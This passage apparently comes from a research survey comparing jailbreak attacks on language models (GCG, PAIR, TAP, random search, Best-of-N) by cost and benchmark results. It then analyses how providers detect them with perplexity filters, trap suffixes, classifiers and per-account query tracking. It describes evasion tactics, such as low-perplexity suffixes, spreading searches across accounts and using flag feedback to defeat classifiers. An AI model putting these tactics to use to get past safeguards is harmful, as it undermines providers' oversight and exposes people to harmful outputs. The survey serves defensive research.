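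Dollar figures often leave out failed runs, and including them can reverse a comparison. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, RAL's average cost to first success was $0.60 and PAL's was $1.54, but RAL failed on 74% of requests and PAL on 52%. At the rate that Sitawarin and colleagues used to price GCG, a failed run that used all 25,000 queries would cost about $1.76. Spreading the cost of those failures over the successes gives roughly $5.60 per success for RAL and $3.50 for PAL.

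The computation a universal suffix takes per request depends on how many requests the attacker uses it for. The search by Zou and colleagues, which optimizes one suffix over 25 requests, takes at most 6,400 forward passes per request when spread over 1,000 requests. That is a fortieth of what a separate search for each request takes. PAIR has to start again for every request, so it may take less computation than the suffix search for one request and more for a thousand. The saving from reusing a suffix disappears if the task needs a new search each time, as it does when the target output is an exact string.

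These figures rarely include human work, such as writing the template for GPT-4o. After Andriushchenko and colleagues published that template, other people could use it without writing their own, but an attacker facing a new model might have to repeat the work.

### Three common benchmarks

HarmBench was an ambitious early attempt to test attacks under the same conditions. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. They wrote 510 harmful tasks, 400 of them text-only, and used them to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. HarmBench fixes the length of the reply at 512 tokens, always takes the model's most likely output, and reserves most of the tasks for the final test so that researchers can't tune an attack on them. None of the attacks worked well on all the models, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack.

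Some of the tasks also require more than public knowledge. One of the researchers searched the web for ten minutes for each of 20 AdvBench requests and found answers to half of them. The same person found no answers for 20 HarmBench tasks that come with background material.

*JailbreakBench* (2024) focuses on making results reproducible. It archives the prompts that each attack produced so other researchers can retest them, and it maintains a public ranking of attacks and defences. It accepts white-box, query-only and transfer attacks, and scores them all with the same measures. The archive is especially useful for closed models because the prompts remain available when a model or a judge changes.

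Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT to provide better requests and finer grading. Its 313 requests have specific, checkable answers, and the main developers' models refused these requests when the researchers chose them. The researchers had found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests are for essentially the same instructions, which gives one subject too much weight.

Two results on the same benchmark may not be comparable. The Best-of-N study used HarmBench's requests but allowed 10,000 tries for each, whereas HarmBench's own procedure takes one reply to each test prompt. Papers also use different subsets of requests. The Best-of-N study used 159, while the study by Boreiko and colleagues used 300.

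### Which results can be compared

In the table below, rows with the same letter come from the same test, so they can be compared. Group A is from Boreiko and colleagues, B from Chao and colleagues, C from Sitawarin and colleagues, and D from Hofer and colleagues. Rows without a letter can't be fairly ranked against any other row. The year is that of the target model.

| Group | Attack | Access to target | Test set | Judge | Tries allowed | ASR | Cost | Target |
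|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | GCG | Weights | 300 HarmBench requests | HarmBench classifier | Attack's own stopping rule | 36% | – | Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) |
| A | Random search with template | Scores | Same | Same | Attack's own stopping rule | 82% | Median 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations | Same |
| A | PAIR | Text | Same | Same | Attack's own stopping rule | 4% | – | Same |
| B | GCG | Weights | 100 JailbreakBench requests | Llama Guard | One search | 56% | 1.8 GPU hours | Vicuna-13B (2023) |
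| B | PAIR | Text | Same | Same | Up to 90 queries | 88% | 34 seconds, about 3 cents | Same |
| C | PAL | Scores, with a surrogate | 50 AdvBench requests | Human readers | Up to 25,000 queries | 48% | $1.54 to first success | Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) |
| C | TAP | Text | Same | Same | TAP's own limit | 4% | $3.85 to first success | Same |
| D | GCG | Weights | 80 agent tasks | Whether the agent acted | Average per try | 23% | 1.5 GPU hours | Qwen3-4B (2025) |
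| D | TAP | Text | Same | Same | Average per try | 45% | 0.6 hours | Same |
| – | Transferred GCG suffixes | None during the search | 388 AdvBench requests | No refusal phrase | 4 messages | 47% | Shared by all requests | GPT-4 (2023) |
| – | GCQ | Scores, with a surrogate | 574 exact strings | Exact match | One match | 86% | Up to 20 cents each, plus GPU time | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (2023) |
| – | Best-of-N | Text | 159 HarmBench requests | GPT-4o and human readers | 100 versions | 50% | $9 for the run | GPT-4o (2024) |
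| – | GCG, short search | Weights | AdvBench | GPT-4o | Average of 10 runs | 4% | 20,000 loss evaluations | GPT-OSS-20B (2025) |

Group A is the best basis for a ranking because it covers ten open models. Random search had an average success rate of 89%, compared with 28% for GCG, 22% for AutoDAN, 13% for PAIR and 10% for BEAST. But random search used its handwritten template, GCG optimized a separate suffix for each request instead of a universal one, and each attack had its own stopping rule. The test therefore compares complete attacks as people would use them, so it can't be used to determine how much of random search's lead comes from token probabilities.

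Groups B and D favour the text-only attack over GCG, while A favours GCG. Even the ranking of two similar attacks, PAIR and TAP, differs between studies. Mehrotra and colleagues found TAP stronger on GPT-4, but *LJ-Bench* found that PAIR did much better on two small open models. The results depend too much on the model and the task to support a general ranking of text-only and gradient attacks.

A comparison is easier to interpret when the researchers change only one part of an attack. Hofer and colleagues ran GCG on two groups of agent tasks, first with its usual gradient shortlist and then with random swaps under the same settings. Random swaps succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%, so the gradient evidently gave no advantage on these tasks. Both versions had the same judge, number of tries and amount of searching, so none of these can explain the result, but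 the test was small and used only one model.

Comparisons on recent commercial models are harder, since outsiders can run GCG on them only by transfer. *Safety Paradox* (2026) compares a new attack with ten earlier ones on all 520 AdvBench requests. Its targets include Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). It optimises the GCG and AutoDAN prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and reuses them on the closed models. The ten earlier attacks include query-based ones, but not PAIR, TAP or random search. A low score for GCG in such a test would show that suffixes from one small model transfer badly, but not how well a gradient search would do with the target's own weights. Only a closed model's developer, or someone it gives access to the weights, can test that.

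## Which attacks a provider can detect

Query-only attacks may be no harder to detect than GCG, even though the best-known ones, PAIR and TAP, write fluent prose and GCG writes nonsense. A provider can look for an attack both in the prompt that finally works and in the messages the attacker sent while searching for it. An attacker who runs GCG on their own hardware may send the provider only one message. Query-only attacks send dozens or thousands of messages, many of which also end in nonsense.

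### How a perplexity filter works

The simplest check on a prompt measures how improbable its text is. It uses the negative natural logarithm of each token's probability, which shows how surprising the token is to a language model, in units called nats. A token with a probability of 5% scores about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 8,100 scores about 9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average score over all n tokens:

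perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 20 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

Suppose a request has 20 ordinary tokens averaging 3 nats of surprisal, and the attacker adds a suffix of 20 tokens averaging 9. The request alone has a perplexity of about 20. The whole prompt averages 6 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 400. A filter can also score the prompt in short windows, and a window that covers only the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100.

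Measuring perplexity in windows matters more as the prompt gets longer. With 180 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, the whole prompt averages 3.6 nats per token and its perplexity falls to about 37, which might pass for normal text. The window covering the suffix still has a perplexity of 8,100.

### Early results against GCG

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters and other simple defences soon after GCG appeared. Their filter flagged a prompt only if its perplexity was higher than that of every plain AdvBench request. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded on 79% of requests without a defence, but none of its prompts passed the filter. Across five models, at most 1% of the prompts passed when the filter scored the whole prompt, and none passed when it scored windows of ten tokens.

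The filter also flagged many harmless prompts. The windowed version flagged an average of 9% of a standard set of ordinary instructions, and 15% when Vicuna computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting one in ten harmless prompts untenable. They suggest a provider could instead pass the flagged prompts to another defence, or use the flags to help identify malicious users.

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix with both low perplexity and low loss. Jain and colleagues tried this with GCG and had trouble achieving both. At the strongest perplexity penalty that still left the attack useful, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. They attributed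 the filter's strength to the weak text optimisers of the time and warned that this could change. Search methods have improved a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to how a newer attack would do against the same filter.

Jain and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target model, which usually removed the suffix:

| Model | Plain request | GCG | GCG after paraphrasing |
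|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing the prompt cancelled nearly all of the suffix's effect. Alpaca complied with almost every request even without the suffix, so it had little safety training to defeat. Paraphrasing also made replies to ordinary prompts about 10% to 15% worse, and it is not secure against an attacker who has the paraphrasing model's weights. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was the paraphraser, GCG found a prompt that made it output ten tokens of adversarial text verbatim, and that text would then reach the target model unchanged.

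A milder defence split the prompt's tokens into smaller pieces, which changes the sequence the model processes but not the text. On Vicuna this cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 52%, but it raised compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix from 6% to 11%, evidently because the model's refusals also depended somewhat on the usual tokens.

Retraining hardly helped when Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful requests and refusals. At best, compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%, and GCG still succeeded 95% of the time. They trained on harmful requests written by people because generating GCG suffixes throughout training would have taken too much computation. The result is weak evidence about training a model on such suffixes.

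### Readability matters more than gradients

Hayase and colleagues concede that a perplexity filter would be effective against GCQ, their query-based attack, because its prompts contain many seemingly random tokens. GCQ picks its token swaps without gradients, but its prompts look as strange as those from the gradient-based attack GCG.

A test by Du and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. They put a whole-prompt perplexity filter in front of three open models and measured the success rates with and without it:

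| Attack | Uses gradients? | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 28% → 4% | 7% → 3% | 71% → 9% |
| AutoDAN | No | 61% → 61% | 29% → 29% | 49% → 49% |
| Random search with template | No | 94% → 94% | 85% → 85% | 77% → 77% |

The filter stopped most of the gradient attack's successful prompts but none from the other attacks. AutoDAN's prompts are readable, so it makes sense that they passed. Random search, the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, produces prompts that end in a nonsensical suffix, like the gradient attack's. But its long handwritten template probably brought the average down, as the 180 ordinary tokens did in the umbrella example.

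Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used a windowed filter in *Beyond AUROC*, and their results support this explanation. They set the threshold so that the filter would flag 1% of real users' harmless prompts. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, it caught every prompt from SAA, a suffix attack that appears to be the same random search, but on Vicuna it caught only 25%. The two tests used different prompts and thresholds, so the window may not account for the whole difference.

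The same windowed filter caught an average of only 9% to 17% of attacks across twelve types of jailbreak, depending on the model. Most of the twelve types consist of fluent text, such as persuasive rewrites, role-play and the prompts generated by PAIR and TAP. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports no detections in 3,000 test records of readable jailbreaks. But it defined these jailbreaks as fluent prompts with perplexity in the normal range, so the filter was almost certain to miss them. The test confirms that such prompts circulate publicly but shows little about how common they are among attacks.

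GCQ doesn't use the target's gradients, but a perplexity filter still catches it. GCG, which does use them, sometimes passes the filter when a penalty on perplexity is added. Greedy Coordinate Diffusion also avoids the target's gradients, but it should be harder for the filter to catch than GCQ because it fills in its prompts with tokens that a diffusion model rates as likely.

A nonsense suffix can help an attacker evade other detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, which compares the target model's internal activations on a new prompt with those on known harmless and harmful prompts. With false alarms limited to 5%, MTK detected 11% of a varied set of 850 SAA prompts on Llama-2 and under 1% on Llama-3. After the researchers removed the suffixes, it detected 94% and 97%, respectively. On these two models, MTK would therefore usually catch an attacker who dropped the suffix to evade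 the perplexity filter. This is a good reason to run both detectors, but the test used published prompts, and an attacker who knew about both detectors could search for a prompt that evades both.

### Snare and safety classifiers

Du and colleagues built Snare (named TrapSuffix in an earlier version of the paper), a defence that interferes with the attacker's search for a suffix. They choose 100 "trap" strings that are rare in ordinary text and fine-tune the model so that a suffix containing one has a lower loss than a similar random suffix. They also shape the gradient so that it favours the trap tokens. A search program tends to move towards these suffixes, most of which produce harmless replies. If one does work, the provider can detect the attack by looking for the trap string.

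Across five suffix attacks and three models, the average success rate fell from 53% to 1%. (The abstract gives "below 0.01%", but the results table lists 0.01, which is 1%.) That figure counts an attack as a failure if its suffix contained a trap string, even when the model complied. The models gave 124 harmful replies, and the fingerprint identified 109 of them. With 100 requests for each attack on each model, there should have been 1,500 attempts, so the models complied in about 8% of attempts and the provider would have missed a harmful reply in about 1%.

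The tracing is less reliable than its average suggests. One attack, designed to transfer between models, accounted for 91 of the 124 successes, and all 91 carried the fingerprint. Tracing identified only 18 of the 33 successes from the other four attacks. False alarms could also be a problem. Du and colleagues' example threshold for tracing, the 80th percentile of ordinary text, could flag up to a fifth of ordinary prompts.

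When attackers knew the trap strings and avoided them, GCG failed on all 25 requests, even with 4,000 steps. But in another test on 25 requests, GCG succeeded on only four (16%) with no defence, so the defence could not have lowered the success rate by much. A stronger attack would make a better test. Snare doesn't cover prompts that work through their meaning, and it requires the developer to fine-tune the model.

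Some existing safety classifiers did equally well in the same experiments. GuardReasoner and WildGuard, two models that judge whether text is harmful, each cut the average attack success rate to 1% or less, whether they checked the prompt or the reply. They needed at least 15 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 16 megabytes for Snare, and took between 2 and 12 seconds. A suffix attack leaves the harmful request in plain words, which probably makes it easier for a classifier to recognise. However, the attackers had optimised their suffixes against the chat models, not the classifiers. Hayase and colleagues' attacks on OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard show that a suffix optimised against a classifier can defeat it. The comparison also doesn't show how many harmless prompts these classifiers would block.

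### What the search sends to the provider

A transferred GCG suffix reaches the provider only after the search is over, whereas a query-only search sends its candidates to the target as it goes. The number of messages varies widely between attacks:

| Attack | Messages to the provider during the search | Prompt that finally works |
|---|---|---|
| GCG on a surrogate, then transfer | None | The request, then nonsense |
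| PAIR and TAP | Typically dozens per request | Fluent prose |
| Best-of-N | Up to 10,000 per request | The request with garbled spelling |
| Random search | Up to 10,000 per restart | A handwritten template, the request, then nonsense |
| PAL | Up to 25,000 per request | The request, then nonsense |
| GCQ against OpenAI's moderation service | 2,000 batches for a 20-token universal suffix, 40,000 for a 5-token one | Harmful text, then nonsense |

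The messages in a suffix search also closely resemble each other. In random search, each prompt repeats the template and the request and changes only a few tokens of the suffix. The attacker needs only the probability of the reply's first token, so the account may request very short replies to thousands of near-identical prompts. An honest customer could do this too, for example when testing a classifier, but it would be unusual.

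The difference between the two approaches is smaller in practice than it appears in the table. Transferring a suffix attack often takes several tries. Zou and colleagues' ensemble could use four messages per request, and Rajput and Subramanyam's generated suffixes needed up to 100. A query-based search that finds a universal suffix leaves its traces once, and the attacker can then use the suffix with one message per request.

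### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Researchers worked on detecting an attacker's search from its queries before suffix attacks on chatbots existed. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) studied image classifiers that customers can query but not download in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. To fool such a classifier, an attacker starts with one image and sends a long series of slightly altered copies, using each answer to choose the next change.

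Their detector keeps a record of each account's queries.

1. A small neural network converts each new image into a list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 most similar images the account has already sent and computes their average distance from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, it reports an attack and clears the account's record.
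4. The provider can then ban the account.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that a random stream of the training images would trigger the detector 0.1% of the time. They then ran two standard attacks to completion. One needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, and the other needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, which is about as often as possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier images and resets after each detection. Both attacks succeeded every time, but if the provider banned an account at each detection, the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to fool the classifier once.

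An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise the queries. Chen and colleagues tried rotating, shifting or brightening each image before sending it, which makes the images less alike but often leaves the classifier's answer the same. When attacks that estimate a gradient from many queries succeeded with these disguises, they still triggered at least 100 detections on average. Later detectors have had more trouble with such attackers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) explains that to keep false alarms low, a detector usually has to treat only very similar queries as related. An attacker can then adapt the search to keep queries just different enough to avoid detection. The paper proposes also tracking how the classifier's output probabilities change over the sequence, which would let the provider use a looser test of similarity.

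Chen and colleagues state that their method can't detect a transferred attack or any search run on the attacker's own computer. Query-only attacks are therefore easier to detect this way than white-box ones.

The approach should suit suffix searches, in which successive prompts share nearly all their text. It should suit PAIR less well, because each rewrite may use a different story for the same underlying request. Honest use of a language model is also more repetitive than a random stream of photographs. A company may send the same page of instructions thousands of times with a different customer's question at the end. A detector that compared whole prompts would flag that company, so the provider would have to allow for text that an account repeats for ordinary reasons.

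Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) brought account-level detection to language models in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, which they describe as the first benchmark of defences that track each user. They studied a different kind of attack, in which someone splits a harmful task into small questions that each seem innocent. A strong model answers the questions, and a weaker model without safeguards combines the answers. With at most twelve calls to GPT-5 per task, this method correctly answered 45% of a set of difficult harmful questions, compared with 13% for PAIR and 1% for asking directly.

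The split-up questions were also harder to detect individually. In a model's internal activations, jailbreak prompts were close to requests that models refuse, while most of the split-up questions were close to harmless ones. Brown and colleagues argue that a provider has to look at all of an account's queries together to recognise the task, and they report that defences which do this are promising. Their results don't show how well those defences would detect GCQ or random search. A suffix search repeats an openly harmful request, so it should be easier to recognise than questions chosen to look unrelated.

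Tracking a conversation does not guarantee detection, however. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up evidence of harm after each turn and stops the conversation when the total gets too high. It did not trigger in 87.9% of the conversations in which a jailbreak succeeded. The attackers had spread their purpose over several harmless-looking turns, so there was little evidence to add up.

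### Why a single flag means little

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from 2023. One of their methods caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks while flagging 1% of the harmless queries. The jailbreaks came from people rather than search programs, so a provider shouldn't expect the same detection rate on suffixes, but the figures still illustrate the problem.

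Suppose that a provider receives a million prompts and 100 of them are attacks. The detector flags about 96 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or 9,999. The share of flags that are correct is

95.9 / (95.9 + 9,999) ≈ 0.95%.

More than 99% of the flagged prompts are harmless. Catching the last four attacks would barely change this, because the false alarms outnumber the attacks by about 100 to 1. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about one harmless prompt in 10,400. The best detector that Piet and colleagues tested caught 99.7% of jailbreaks with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but at those rates only about 9% of the flags in this example would be correct.

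The false alarm rate in practice may also be higher than the provider intended. Tehabsim and colleagues used a curated collection of instructions to set thresholds, aiming to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The windowed perplexity filter flagged 12% to 17% of prompts from real users, evidently because chatbot users write less predictable text than people who write examples for a dataset.

Small changes in the threshold can matter just as much for detection. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of SAA prompts at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and all SAA prompts at one that flagged 7.6%. Most of the attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but just below the first threshold. A provider that chose a detector by its average ranking would not notice this gap.

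Detectors also go out of date. When Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of their data and never retrained it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it weekly on its own outputs, without new human labels, kept the miss rate at about 0.3%. They note that this works when jailbreaks change gradually but fails on completely new kinds.

### Counting flags per account

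A provider can make an imperfect detector much more useful by counting flags for each account. If the detector flags 1% of harmless prompts, an honest customer who sends 1,000 prompts should get about 10 flags. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so most such customers will get between 4 and 16 flags, and the probability of one reaching 50 by chance is well below one in a trillion.

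Long query-only searches are at a disadvantage because every extra message gives the provider another chance to notice the attack, even with a weak detector. A detector that flags only 5% of the messages in a search is nearly useless for blocking individual prompts, but it still produces about 50 flags over 1,000 messages.

In practice, though, false positives aren't independent. A crime novelist or a security researcher may write many prompts that resemble attacks, and a programmer may send a lot of text with high perplexity. Each could collect 50 flags without attempting an attack. A high count therefore justifies having someone review the account, but not banning it automatically.

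Short searches are harder to pick out because honest accounts can also get several flags by chance. An honest account that sends 30 prompts should get 0.3 flags on average, but with independent errors, about 3,300 of every million such accounts would get three or more. PAIR and TAP often succeed with about 30 messages, and their fluent prompts are less likely to set off a filter. The claim that query-only attacks are harder to detect comes closest to being true for these two.

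An attacker can also split a long search among many accounts. If 100 accounts send 10 messages each, a detector that flags 5% of messages produces one flag for every two accounts, and no single account stands out. Chen and colleagues assume that each new account requires something like a valid phone number or credit card, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to get. A provider that compared prompts across accounts would see that they contain the same request, but it would have to store and search far more customer data.

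The provider's response can give the attacker information. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues reported that an automated attack had got past deployed classifiers using only the knowledge of whether each query was flagged. As a precaution for image classifiers, Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the detection.

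This kind of counting doesn't help with a suffix that someone prepared elsewhere and sends once, because the provider sees only the prompt and the reply. Active Monitoring, the method that caught 95.9% of jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime*, is designed for such prompts. It separates the suspected jailbreak text from the request, attaches that text to several other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the model complies with those too. Piet and colleagues found that it detected new kinds of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, better than their detector that was retrained weekly. It works because a universal suffix has the same effect on many requests. A suffix optimised for a single request could escape detection if it had no effect on the others.
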